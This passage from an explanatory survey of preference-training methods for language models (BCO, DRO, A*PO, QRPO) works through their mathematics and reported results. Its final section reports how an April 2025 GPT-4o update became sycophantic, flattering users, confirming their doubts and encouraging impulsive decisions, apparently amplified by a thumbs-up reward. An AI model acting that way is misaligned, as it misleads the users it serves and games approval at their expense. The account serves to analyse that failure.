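log(1 + e^−a) + log(1 + e^−b) = log[ (1 + e^−a)(1 + e^−b) ] = log(1 + e^−(a+b) + e^−a + e^−b).

The last expression has two extra terms inside the logarithm, e^−a and e^−b. Both are positive, so the classifier loss is always larger than the DPO loss, and the same holds for averages over many pairs.

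### What the bound guarantees

The inequality means that a low classifier loss limits how high the DPO loss can be, but the policy that minimizes one need not minimize the other. It therefore doesn't fully support Jung and colleagues' conclusion that training the classifier implicitly minimizes the DPO loss.

The bound guarantees that the liked response has the higher logit whenever the classifier's losses on the two responses sum to less than 2 log 2 ≈ 1.386. If the sum averages 0.35 over a data set, at most about a quarter of the pairs can be in the wrong order.

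A high classifier loss does not imply a high DPO loss. If the preferred response has a logit of 10 and the rejected one has a logit of 8, the classifier loss is 8.0, although the order is correct and the DPO loss is only 0.127. When users contradict each other, no policy can reach a low classifier loss, and the loss may then be too high to guarantee a low DPO loss.

*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) describes and extends a theorem about *regret*, the amount by which an error exceeds the lowest achievable one. If the two classes, here liked and disliked responses, have equal total weight, the regret in the classifier's loss bounds its regret in ranking. A classifier whose loss is close to the lowest achievable therefore ranks liked responses above disliked ones almost as well as possible, even if that loss is far from zero.

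Neither result orders two liked responses.

### The reward shift

Suppose a liked response has a logit of 3 and a disliked one a logit of 1. The order is correct, but the unshifted classifier gives the disliked response a 73% chance of being liked, so its loss is large. Jung and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting a constant δ from every logit. The difference between the two logits stays the same, so the classifier loss is still an upper bound on the DPO loss.

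The table shows the effect of δ = 2. The last two columns give the strength of the push on each response, which is the size of the gradient coefficient divided by β.

| Loss | Value | Push on the liked response | Push on the disliked response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Classifier, δ = 0 | 1.362 | 0.047 | 0.731 |
| Classifier, δ = 2 | 0.627 | 0.269 | 0.269 |

With the shift, the two extra terms become e^(−(q_w−δ)) and e^(q_l−δ). Their sum is smallest when δ is halfway between the logits, which in this example reduces it from 2.77 to 0.74. The shift also balances the update, which would otherwise almost entirely push the disliked response down.

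For a whole data set, Jung and colleagues set δ to the midpoint between the average logit of the liked responses and that of the disliked ones. They use a moving average to keep δ stable during training.

A single δ cannot be the midpoint of every pair of logits. Suppose the liked and disliked logits are 5 and 3 on an easy prompt and −1 and −3 on a hard one, so that δ is 1. Both pairs have a DPO loss of 0.127, but each has a classifier loss of 2.145. Nearly all of the gradient goes to lowering the disliked answer's logit on the easy prompt and raising the liked answer's logit on the hard one. Like KTO's reference point, δ changes the size of each example's update but not its direction, so it does not replace the prompt baseline V(x).

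BCO's δ can fall below zero, unlike KTO's reference point. Suppose training has lowered the probabilities of both a liked and a disliked response, and their logits are −1 and −5. BCO uses δ = −3 and counts both as correctly classified, while KTO still treats the liked response as below its reference point. Jung and colleagues argue that KTO's limit at zero obstructs training, because the average logit has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. Their formula for that average, −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), holds for responses sampled from the reference model, but stored responses often come from elsewhere. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the limit biases their estimate upwards, and accept this because it also reduces the variance.

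The other difference from KTO is that BCO's loss uses log σ, as DPO's does, so it pushes hardest on the examples the policy gets most wrong, which KTO almost ignores. The policy therefore keeps learning from difficult examples, but also from accidental clicks. Jung and colleagues recommend BCO to developers who want to treat all samples equally, and *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) likewise credits it with preserving the gradient across samples.

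### When likes and dislikes come from different prompts

In paired data, every prompt has one liked and one disliked response, so the prompt doesn't predict the label. A log of user reactions usually has one response per prompt. If a model writes well and codes badly, most likes will come from writing prompts and most dislikes from coding prompts.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 likes, 800 of them for writing, and 1,000 dislikes, 800 of them for coding. A classifier can assign a logit of +1.39 to every writing response and −1.39 to every coding response. This lowers the combined loss from 1.386 to about 1.00 without using any information about quality. The classifier scores a randomly drawn liked response above a randomly drawn disliked one 64% of the time, but it gives any two responses on the same topic the same score.

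The bound on the DPO loss still holds here, but it covers every pairing of a liked response with a disliked one, and most of these pairs answer different prompts. It therefore guarantees little about the policy's task of choosing between responses to the same prompt. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025) describes KTO and BCO as classification of samples from an aligned and an unaligned distribution. A classifier can use any difference between the two distributions, including their topics.

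A policy cannot make every possible answer to a writing prompt more likely, because the probabilities must sum to one. It can, however, raise the probability of the stored writing answers by taking it from answers nobody has judged, and lower the probability of the stored coding answers by shifting it to answers nobody has judged. Training would then reinforce the model's existing writing habits and move it away from its coding habits, including the good ones.

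The 2024 version addresses this with *underlying distribution matching*. Let p_+(x) be the share of likes that come from prompt x and p_−(x) the share of dislikes. The loss for each disliked response is multiplied by the *density ratio*

w(x) = p_+(x)/p_−(x).

In the example, the weighted dislikes have the same mix of topics as the likes.

| Prompts | Likes | Dislikes | Density ratio | Weighted dislikes |
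|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 800 | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| Coding | 200 | 800 | 0.25 | 200 |

One can see why this helps from the logit that a classifier free to choose any value would assign. With equal numbers of likes and dislikes, that logit is

log( p_+(x)/p_−(x) ) + log( p_+(y|x)/p_−(y|x) ),

where p_+(y|x) and p_−(y|x) are the distributions of liked and disliked responses to the prompt. The first term depends only on the prompt, and the weighting removes it. The second term compares responses to the same prompt, so the correction does some of the work of a prompt baseline.

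Jung and colleagues estimate the ratio with a second classifier, which takes only the prompt as input and predicts whether its response was liked. The predicted odds, P(like|x)/P(dislike|x), equal the density ratio if the log has as many likes as dislikes. If there are nine dislikes for every like, the odds must be multiplied by 9. The classifier uses a small frozen model with 137 million parameters to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, followed by eight logistic regressions trained on different parts of the data.

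### What the density ratio cannot correct

The correction assumes that, after weighting by prompt, any remaining difference between the liked and disliked data reflects the quality of the responses. This assumption fails if most likes date from an older version of the model, because the classifier can then learn to recognize that version's style. It also fails if, for code, beginners give most of the likes and experts give most of the dislikes. Weighting by prompt does not correct for these differences, or for those caused by who chooses to give feedback.

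Prompts that receive only likes or only dislikes cause a further problem. If nobody likes any coding answer, the density ratio for coding is zero, so every coding dislike drops out of training and the policy learns nothing from the failures that users reported most often. If nobody dislikes a writing answer, the ratio for writing is infinite, but there are no disliked responses for it to apply to. The writing likes then keep their full weight with nothing to balance them.

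Few people type exactly the same words, so nearly every prompt in a user log appears only in the thumbs-up data or only in the thumbs-down data. The method works only because the classifier groups similar prompts. If it groups them too coarsely, it may correct for the difference between writing and coding prompts but miss the difference between easy and hard coding questions. If it memorizes individual prompts, the weights become extreme.

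Developers can limit extreme weights, but this makes the correction incomplete. Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*, the documentation for BCO in the open-source library TRL, describes distribution matching as an option that keeps the ratio between 0.5 and 10 by default. In the example, the coding dislikes would have a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.25 and count as 400 dislikes against 200 likes, so coding answers would still look worse as a group. However, the lower limit ensures that dislikes on prompts without any likes still contribute to training.

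### Results on paired data and converted ratings

The 2025 version tests BCO without distribution matching. Jung and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They first fine-tuned the models on the preferred responses, then applied each method to UltraFeedback and to Capybara, another public preference data set. GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with the preferred responses in the test set.

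The plain classifier loss beat fine-tuning alone in every case but did worse than DPO. With the reward shift added, it matched DPO in most cases. BCO's average win rate was higher than DPO's for the two larger models on UltraFeedback, but the difference was not statistically significant. KTO beat fine-tuning alone but in most cases did worse than DPO.

A second experiment used HelpSteer2, in which annotators rated helpfulness from 0 to 4. For BCO and KTO, the researchers turned a 4 into a thumbs-up and anything lower into a thumbs-down. For DPO, they paired the two responses to each prompt and dropped pairs with equal ratings. All methods used the same training prompts. BCO had a higher win rate than DPO for all four models, while KTO beat DPO only for the two small ones.

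The labels probably explain part of BCO's lead. If two responses have ratings of 2 and 1, DPO treats the first as the winner, while BCO receives two dislikes. BCO therefore gets information about absolute quality that the pairs leave out. The conversion also puts some hard prompts entirely on the disliked side, and BCO did well without correcting for this. But the test doesn't show how BCO would do on real user reactions, because paid annotators rated every response and usually saw both answers to a prompt.

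### Results with mismatched prompts

The experiments with mismatched prompts appear only in the 2024 version. They simulated user feedback with UltraFeedback, whose helpfulness scores come from an AI judge. For responses by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a score of 5 became a thumbs-up and any lower score a thumbs-down. The labels were balanced for chat prompts but mostly thumbs-down for question-answering prompts and for tasks from FLAN, a collection of language-processing exercises.

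Jung and colleagues trained StableLM 2 1.6B on these labels and had a language model judge its responses against GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

| Training | Win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|
| Classifier loss | 12.18% |
| With reward shift | 13.75% |
| With distribution matching | 14.84% |
| With both | 16.16% |

The win rates are low because GPT-3.5 Turbo is a much stronger model. In the table, the two techniques separately add 1.57 and 2.66 points, and together they add 3.98, slightly less than the sum of the separate gains. This suggests that their effects are roughly additive, whereas Jung and colleagues say that neither technique helps significantly on its own and that the combination brings a large improvement.

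The figures need some caution because the table has no margins of error and one of its results differs from the text. Using eight prompt classifiers instead of one raised the win rate from 14.60% to 16.16% in the table, but from 21.59% to 25.09% in the text.

Distribution matching improved BCO's results in all six combinations of two base models and three models whose responses were labeled. KTO failed to improve StableLM in two of them. In another test, the researchers varied how often prompts from a given task appeared with liked responses. When FLAN prompts appeared mainly with rejected ones, KTO and BCO without matching fell below the fine-tuned starting model on that task, while BCO with matching stayed above it.

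One of the other weightings tested applied the inverse ratio to the liked responses instead of weighting the disliked ones. It gave the best result on labels for Llama 2 7B Chat's responses but did worse than no matching on labels for GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The choice of side to reweight therefore affects results, even though reweighting either one equalizes the mix of prompts.

### Why KTO did worse than in its own paper

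KTO did worse than DPO on UltraFeedback and Capybara. This contrasts with the results of Ethayarajh and colleagues, who found the two methods about equal after fine-tuning on a mixture of other preference data. They also found that KTO did better than DPO on most benchmarks with UltraFeedback.

The learning rate is one possible reason. The 2024 version used 10⁻⁶ for DPO, KTO and BCO, and the 2025 version also kept its settings the same across experiments, except for the number of passes through the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues give 5 × 10⁻⁷ as DPO's default for models with 8 billion parameters and recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO. A shared rate of 10⁻⁶ is twice the default for DPO and a fifth of the recommended value for KTO, although smaller models may need lower rates. This may not be the whole explanation, because KTO matched DPO in the KTO paper's main experiment, which also used a shared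 rate. But preference training in that experiment improved the smaller models so little beyond fine-tuning that a difference would have been hard to see.

Fine-tuning on the liked responses also moves KTO's reference point towards zero, but both teams fine-tuned on preferred responses first, so this is not a clear difference between their experiments.

One result in the KTO paper counts against BCO. A variant of KTO with log σ, the shape that BCO uses, did much worse than standard KTO on GSM8K and BBH. The variant kept KTO's reference point, so it was not quite BCO. These benchmarks also measure correct answers to mathematics and reasoning problems, whereas Jung and colleagues measured which responses a judge preferred. BCO's loss could be better for producing responses that judges like, and KTO's for preserving accuracy. Testing this would require tuning each method separately and evaluating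 both on the same tasks.

### BCO as an addition to DPO

Some developers use BCO on paired data to supplement DPO. *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models for images and text sometimes gave repetitive answers or reasoned poorly after large-scale training with DPO alone. Its method, Mixed Preference Optimization, adds three losses together. The DPO loss trains the model on which of two responses is better, the BCO loss trains it on whether each response is good in itself, and the third loss trains it to reproduce the preferred response word by word.

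The multimodal models *InternVL3* (2025) and *Skywork R1V2* (2025) were trained with the same combination. The BCO term addresses a weakness of DPO, whose loss can fall even when the probabilities of both responses decline. Each prompt has both a preferred and a rejected response, so the classifier cannot predict the label from the topic, and a density ratio is unnecessary.

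## Direct regression on scalar rewards

KTO and BCO use a label to decide whether a response should become more or less likely, and neither has a baseline for each prompt. Three other methods take a numerical score and calculate how likely the response should become. They start from the optimal policy of the KL-penalised objective, for which r(x, y) − V(x) equals β times the log-ratio. With u(x, y) for the log-ratio of the policy in training, they use least squares to bring the two sides together, minimising the average of

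( r(x, y) − V(x) − β u(x, y) )².

Each term needs only one response and its score. For example, with β = 0.5 and a baseline V(x) of 0.66, a response that scores 0.9 has a target log-ratio of 0.48. The methods differ in how they obtain V(x). Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) learns it with a second network, A∗PO estimates it from samples of the reference model, and Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) changes the scores so that V(x) is known in advance.

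### DRO: learning the baseline

Richemond and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed DRO for stored data with one response and one score per prompt. It trains the policy and a value network V together by minimizing half the squared error above, averaged over the stored responses. If a response scores higher than V(x) + βu, the update raises both the response's probability and V(x).

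Their main theorem is that this loss has a unique optimum, the optimal policy paired with the true prompt baseline. This pair has zero loss. Any other pair with zero loss would also need every squared term to be zero, so its policy would equal π_ref · exp((r − V)/β) for its own V. The policy's probabilities must sum to one, which happens only when V is the true baseline.

The last step requires an equation for every response the reference model can write. The theorem therefore assumes that the stored responses come from a source that can produce exactly the same responses as the reference model, and that there are enough of them to include every possible response.

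A log with one response per prompt is far from this condition. If the only stored response scores 0.6 and β is 0.5, the loss is zero with a baseline of 0.66 and a log-ratio of −0.12, but also with a baseline of 0.5 and a log-ratio of +0.20. The data for this prompt is therefore not enough to determine whether the response should become more or less likely. In practice, the value network has to infer the baseline from similar prompts, so DRO depends on how well it generalises.

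### Why a wrong baseline causes bias

With stored responses, a wrong baseline changes the policy that training ends with, instead of only adding noise.

Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 50% each, A scores 0.6, B scores 0.9, and β is 0.5. The correct baseline is 0.77, and the optimal policy gives A a probability of 35%. Now suppose A makes up 80% of the logged answers, perhaps because an older model produced it more often. With the correct baseline, the first update lowers A's probability. With a baseline of zero, both scores are positive, so training pushes both answers up. The total push is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for A and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for B, so the policy moves towards the worse answer. If training continues until the loss stops falling, A's probability ends up at about 64%.

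More data from the same log would not correct this. If the policy had written the responses itself, each answer would appear half the time, and the pushes of 0.30 and 0.45 would favour B even without a baseline.

Richemond and colleagues prove a bound that covers both situations. The error in a response's log-probability is at most 2/β times the largest value, over all responses, of

| error in V(x) | · | 1 − π(y|x)/μ(y|x) |,

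where μ is the distribution of the stored responses and the error in V(x) is measured against the best baseline for the trained policy. The bound is zero if the baseline is right or if the data come from the policy itself.

### DRO compared with KTO

Richemond and colleagues experimented with two models from T5, an older family of Google language models. The models had 770 million and 3 billion parameters and had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Richemond and colleagues trained them on UltraFeedback, with scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. KTO needs yes/no labels, so they labeled a response good if its score was above its batch's average. They used Google's PaLM 2 to judge the results on 5,000 test prompts.

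| Comparison | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRO's win rate against the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO's win rate against the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO's win rate against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

DRO beat KTO at both model sizes, but by less with the larger model. The researchers tried three values of β for KTO and used the best, 5.0, which was the largest tested, so a larger value might have done better. DRO also had more information, because it received the numerical scores while KTO received only the labels made from them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the two methods would compare if both learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.

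The judge may also have favoured long answers. Richemond and colleagues attribute DRO's wins to helpfulness and concision, but the DRO model's response was the longer one in most of the eight examples they print. In one, the task was to say whether a book review was good or bad, and the DRO model wrote a paragraph that called the review both positive and ambivalent.

### The constant-baseline criticism of KTO

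Richemond and colleagues object that KTO assumes the same partition function for every prompt in a batch. Matrenok and colleagues, who developed QRPO, say that KTO drops it.

When DRO's value network had to use a single value as the baseline for the whole batch, the smaller model's win rate against its starting version fell from 76.6% to 72.1%. These runs were shorter than the main ones, but the 4.5-point drop is much smaller than DRO's 11.4-point lead over KTO at this size, so the constant baseline probably explains only part of KTO's weaker results. Using one network for both the policy and the values lowered DRO's win rate far more, to 55.5%.

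Richemond and colleagues also tried a version that has no value network and instead measures each response against the batch average. It beat the starting model but did worse than full DRO.

The criticism applies fully when a developer labels responses with one threshold for all prompts, as in the comparison with DRO. It matters less for labels made by splitting pairs, because those labels don't depend on how hard the prompt is.

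### A∗PO: estimating the baseline from samples

If a program can check answers, a developer can estimate V(x) before training begins. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, do this for mathematics problems, where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Their method, A∗PO, has two stages:

1. The reference model writes eight answers to each training prompt, and the program scores them. The estimate of V(x) is β₁ log of the average of exp(r/β₁), with β₁ = 0.5.
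2. In each training step, the current policy writes one new answer per prompt. The program scores it, and the policy trains on the squared error with the stored estimate of V(x) and a much smaller β₂ of 0.001.

The table shows the estimated baseline for different numbers of correct reference answers. The last two columns give r − V(x), which sets the direction and strength of the first update.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Estimated V(x) | New answer correct | New answer wrong |
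|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.29 | +0.71 | −0.29 |
| 4 | 0.72 | +0.28 | −0.72 |
| 7 | 0.94 | +0.06 | −0.94 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 |

A rare success on a hard problem has a large effect on training, and so does a rare failure on an easy one. GRPO gives rare outcomes similar weight, but it needs several new answers to each prompt at every training step. Wrong answers to a problem that the reference model never solved have no effect at first, so the developer can leave such problems out. In one experiment, leaving them out cut training time by 28% without reducing accuracy.

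Eight samples are enough here because the scores are bounded and β₁ is large. With β₁ = 0.5, exp(r/β₁) is either 1 or 7.4, so one lucky answer cannot dominate the average. With a value of 0.001 in both stages, the estimate would be almost 1 for any problem that the reference model solved even once, so correct answers would have almost no effect.

Brantley and colleagues prove that the policy approaches the optimum if the reference model has some minimum chance of solving every problem, but the proof uses a single β, while the experiments use two. In the experiments, a correct answer to a problem with four correct reference answers has a target log-ratio of 0.28/0.001, or about 280, which no policy can reach because probabilities cannot exceed one.

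The method can still work when V(x) is inaccurate, because the answers in the second stage come from the current policy and the error only adds noise. In this respect, A∗PO resembles PPO with a baseline calculated in advance. Better estimates still help. Accuracy rose as the researchers used more reference answers, with little gain beyond eight.

### What A∗PO saves

Brantley and colleagues compared A∗PO with PPO, GRPO and REBEL. REBEL also uses least squares, but it fits the difference between two responses' scores, so V(x) cancels. GRPO used two answers per prompt, compared with 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B after training on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Training time includes the first stage of A∗PO.

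| Method | Hours | GPU memory used | KL from the reference model | MATH500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | 62.8% | 39.6% |
| PPO | 20.5 | 92.8% | 0.133 | 74.4% | 55.5% |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 77.8% | 0.172 | 73.2% | 55.9% |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 98.8% | 0.124 | 74.6% | 56.9% |
| A∗PO | 11.0 | 76.6% | 0.078 | 76.2% | 56.3% |

A∗PO clearly saves time, but the differences in accuracy are small. MATH500 has 500 problems, so a score near 75% has a standard error of about 2 points. GRPO scored slightly higher than A∗PO on this test with one of the two smaller Qwen models, and REBEL did with the other. According to the abstract, A∗PO saves over 30% of memory compared with all three methods, but in the MATH experiments it saved that much only against REBEL on the smaller models. It saved less than 2% against GRPO.

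A∗PO was also fastest with long chains of reasoning, taking 49 hours compared with 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO. A∗PO and PPO had nearly the same average accuracy on four sets of competition problems (21.6% and 21.5%). But given 32 attempts at each problem, the model trained with PPO solved 55.0% of the problems at least once, compared with 50.8% for the model trained with A∗PO.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) applies the same loss to answers from a slightly outdated copy of the policy. It uses that copy as the reference model and estimates V(x) from groups of the copy's answers. Because the answers no longer come from the current policy, an inaccurate baseline can bias training again.

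### QRPO: replacing scores with quantiles

Estimating V(x) by sampling works less well when the reward model's scores have no upper limit, because a few very high scores can dominate the estimate. Matrenok and colleagues avoid this by replacing each score with its *quantile* q, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher.

The distribution of these quantiles is known even if the distribution of the original scores is not. By definition, 30% of the reference model's responses have a quantile of at most 0.3, 80% have a quantile of at most 0.8, and so on. If ties are rare, the quantiles are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. The partition function is the average of exp(q/β) over the reference model's responses, which becomes

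Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β ( exp(1/β) − 1 ).

The baseline is β log Z, which is the same for every prompt. With β = 0.1 it is 0.77, so responses in the top 23% should become more likely and all others less likely. With β = 0.01 it is 0.95, so only about the top 5% should become more likely.

For example, suppose ten reference responses to a prompt score −1.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.6 and 4.0. The table shows how QRPO would treat stored responses with various scores when β = 0.1.

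| Score | Quantile | Target log-ratio | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.7 | −0.70 | × 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 0.8 | +0.30 | × 1.35 |
| 3.0 | 0.9 | +1.30 | × 3.7 |
| 4.5 | 1.0 | +2.30 | × 10 |
| 50 | 1.0 | +2.30 | × 10 |

A score of 50 has no more effect than one of 4.5. This protects the policy from a reward model's occasional mistakes, but it also removes real differences between excellent answers. Matrenok and colleagues show that the optimal policy behaves roughly like sampling 1/β + 1 responses (here, eleven) from the reference model and keeping the best.

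QRPO has an exact baseline but must still estimate the quantile. With ten reference responses, an estimate of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.13, much larger than its distance from the threshold of 0.77, so even the direction of the update for a single response is uncertain. These errors partly average out over many prompts and are far smaller than the errors from estimating V(x) directly with the original scores.

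Using quantiles also turns each score back into a comparison with other responses to the same prompt. In the worked example, the easy prompt's scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 become 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and so do the hard prompt's scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The policy gets a separate target for each response, but the targets no longer reflect whether the answers to a prompt are good overall or how far apart they are.

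Pass/fail scores need a different formula because they produce many ties. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model solves a problem 5% of the time. A failed answer scores at least as high as 95% of the reference model's answers, so its quantile is 0.95. This is above the ordinary threshold of 0.77, so training would make failures more likely. Matrenok and colleagues give a corrected partition function for scores with few possible values, but the signal remains weak. The corrected optimum raises the success rate only from 5% to 8%, while the original scores of 0 and 1 would raise it to 99.9%. A smaller β would reduce this difference.

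### QRPO compared with methods that use pairs

Matrenok and colleagues trained Llama 8B and Mistral 7B on two data sets, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback. They compared QRPO with REBEL, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for length and needs no reference model. All four methods used scores from the same reward model, ArmoRM. QRPO used the scores' quantiles and REBEL their differences, while DPO and SimPO used only which response scored higher. Each method had a budget of 225 training runs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length.

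| Model and data | Before training | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 18.1% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 18.1% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 27.6% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 27.2% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO did best with Llama and about as well as the best other method with Mistral. In a second experiment, the models wrote programs for LeetCode problems, and the score was the share of test cases passed. QRPO raised this share from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL and 22.3% for SimPO. Matrenok and colleagues argue that the other methods lose information when they convert scores to preferences. Their argument doesn't explain why REBEL did worse than DPO, since REBEL kept the size of the score differences and DPO discarded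 it.

The number of reference responses also complicates the claim that QRPO succeeds because it uses absolute scores. The best models used only one reference response per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With only one, the quantile is either 0 or 1, so QRPO learns only whether the training response is at least as good as that reference response. More reference responses helped mainly when the training responses also came from the reference model.

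The best chat models also benefited little from having a fixed target for each response. QRPO should prevent a known problem with DPO, in which preferred and rejected responses both become less likely. On a data set of such pairs, it prevented this with β = 0.1, but not with β between 0.0001 and 0.01. The best chat results came from a β of 0.0003, where training mostly makes the training responses less likely and relies on the model to shift probability towards better text by itself. Matrenok and colleagues report that models trained this way improved quickly and later deteriorated sharply. For general-purpose models, they recommend several rounds of training with a larger β, using fresh responses in each round.

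The QRPO paper does not test QRPO against the other point-wise methods. It leaves out DRO because there was no public implementation, and KTO because an earlier study had found it weaker than DPO and SimPO. The paper also does not compare QRPO with PPO or GRPO.

### Length bias

Training on preferences often makes a model write longer answers, because judges tend to prefer them. For the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, Matrenok and colleagues compared the length of each response with the lengths of the reference model's responses to the same prompt. Relatively longer responses tended to have higher log-ratios in the models trained with DPO and SimPO, although SimPO's responses were shorter on average than DPO's. The models trained with QRPO and REBEL showed no such trend.

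ArmoRM was trained to avoid favouring long answers, and the researchers suspect that this benefit is lost when its scores are converted to binary preferences. REBEL's result fits that explanation. QRPO's result fits it less well, because QRPO used only one reference response per prompt on this data set, so its signal was also binary. QRPO's different loss, or its comparison with a reference response, may have contributed to its result.

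### What scores and preferences identify in theory

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, ask what a learner can recover from stored sequences of decisions when feedback comes only at the end. In one setting, each sequence has a noisy score that on average equals the sum of the hidden rewards for its steps. In the other, a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model chooses between two sequences.

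Preferences identify only differences between total rewards, but these are enough to determine the best policy. For a sequence of H steps and n examples, Ren and Xie prove that the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to H²/√n with either scores or preferences, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the data and the judge. They also prove that no method using scores can improve on this rate. The shortfall therefore shrinks no faster with more data when learning from scores, though scores may still require fewer examples in practice.

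This supports Rafailov and colleagues' view that the overall level of the scores does not affect the policy. But every sequence in the theory starts from the same situation, which corresponds to many responses to one prompt. The theory does not cover a log with thousands of prompts and one response to each, where preferences are unavailable and a learner needs a baseline for every prompt.

Learning becomes much harder when the final score is 1 only if every step succeeds. Ren and Xie construct a problem with H steps and two choices at each step, where the number of examples any method needs grows as 2^H. With 20 steps, a method needs more than 260,000 stored sequences to guarantee an average shortfall below 1/8. Almost all of these sequences fail, and a failure doesn't show which step was wrong. A∗PO avoids the most extreme cases by assuming that the reference model already solves each problem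 some of the time.

### What each method needs from the scorer

The choice between the three methods depends mainly on whether a developer can obtain scores for new responses.

| Method | Source of V(x) | Extra scored responses per prompt | Responses used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | a second network | none | stored |
| A∗PO | samples from the reference model | 8 | new, from the current policy |
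| QRPO | a formula, after conversion to quantiles | 1 to 20 | stored or new |

A test program or reward model can score as many responses as needed, so all three methods are possible. In a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, each entry records one person's reaction to one response, and the developer can't ask that person to rate eight more. QRPO would also be hard to apply because these ratings don't always determine a response's quantile. A liked response always has a quantile of 1, but the quantile of a disliked response is the share of the reference model's responses that the user would also have disliked, which the log does not record.

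A developer could train a reward model on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and use it to score the extra responses. This brings back the separate training stage, and the policy then learns from the reward model's predictions of what users would like.

DRO can use the log directly, with 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. At the start of training, its value network would learn how often users like the responses to each kind of prompt. If they like 10% of coding answers and 90% of writing answers, the update toward a liked coding answer has a weight of 0.9, and the update toward a liked writing answer has a weight of only 0.1. This reduces the problem of likes and dislikes coming from different topics, which BCO needs a density ratio to handle. However, Richemond and colleagues tested DRO only on UltraFeedback, where an AI judge scored every response, so their results don't measure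 the effect of users choosing when to react.

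## Reactions of chat users as rewards

Chatbot users see one answer and can choose to react by pressing a button under it, so their feedback is point-wise. Companies that run chatbots log these reactions, and OpenAI and Meta have both described the results of training on such data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two posts explaining the failure, the company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

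OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* indicates that the company already used such ratings to shape the model's behaviour, so the update gave them a larger role. The update also included more recent data and changes to the model's memory of users.

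OpenAI established that the update added this reward and that the released model was sycophantic, but it only suspects that the reward contributed to the sycophancy. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. Retraining the model with one change left out at a time could separate these causes, but neither post reports such a test.

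A modest change in weights can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.1 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the total weight, the candid answer leads by 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.02. At 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.02. These numbers are invented because the posts give no weights.

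The tests before release mostly looked good. In a trial with a small number of users, thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive user data. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had used thumbs ratings both as a training reward and as a measure of success, so good ratings in the trial could not reveal that the ratings were misleading.

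OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials go well. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In the shorter post, it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction in training. OpenAI did not say in either post that it would stop using thumbs ratings.

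### Love reactions at Meta

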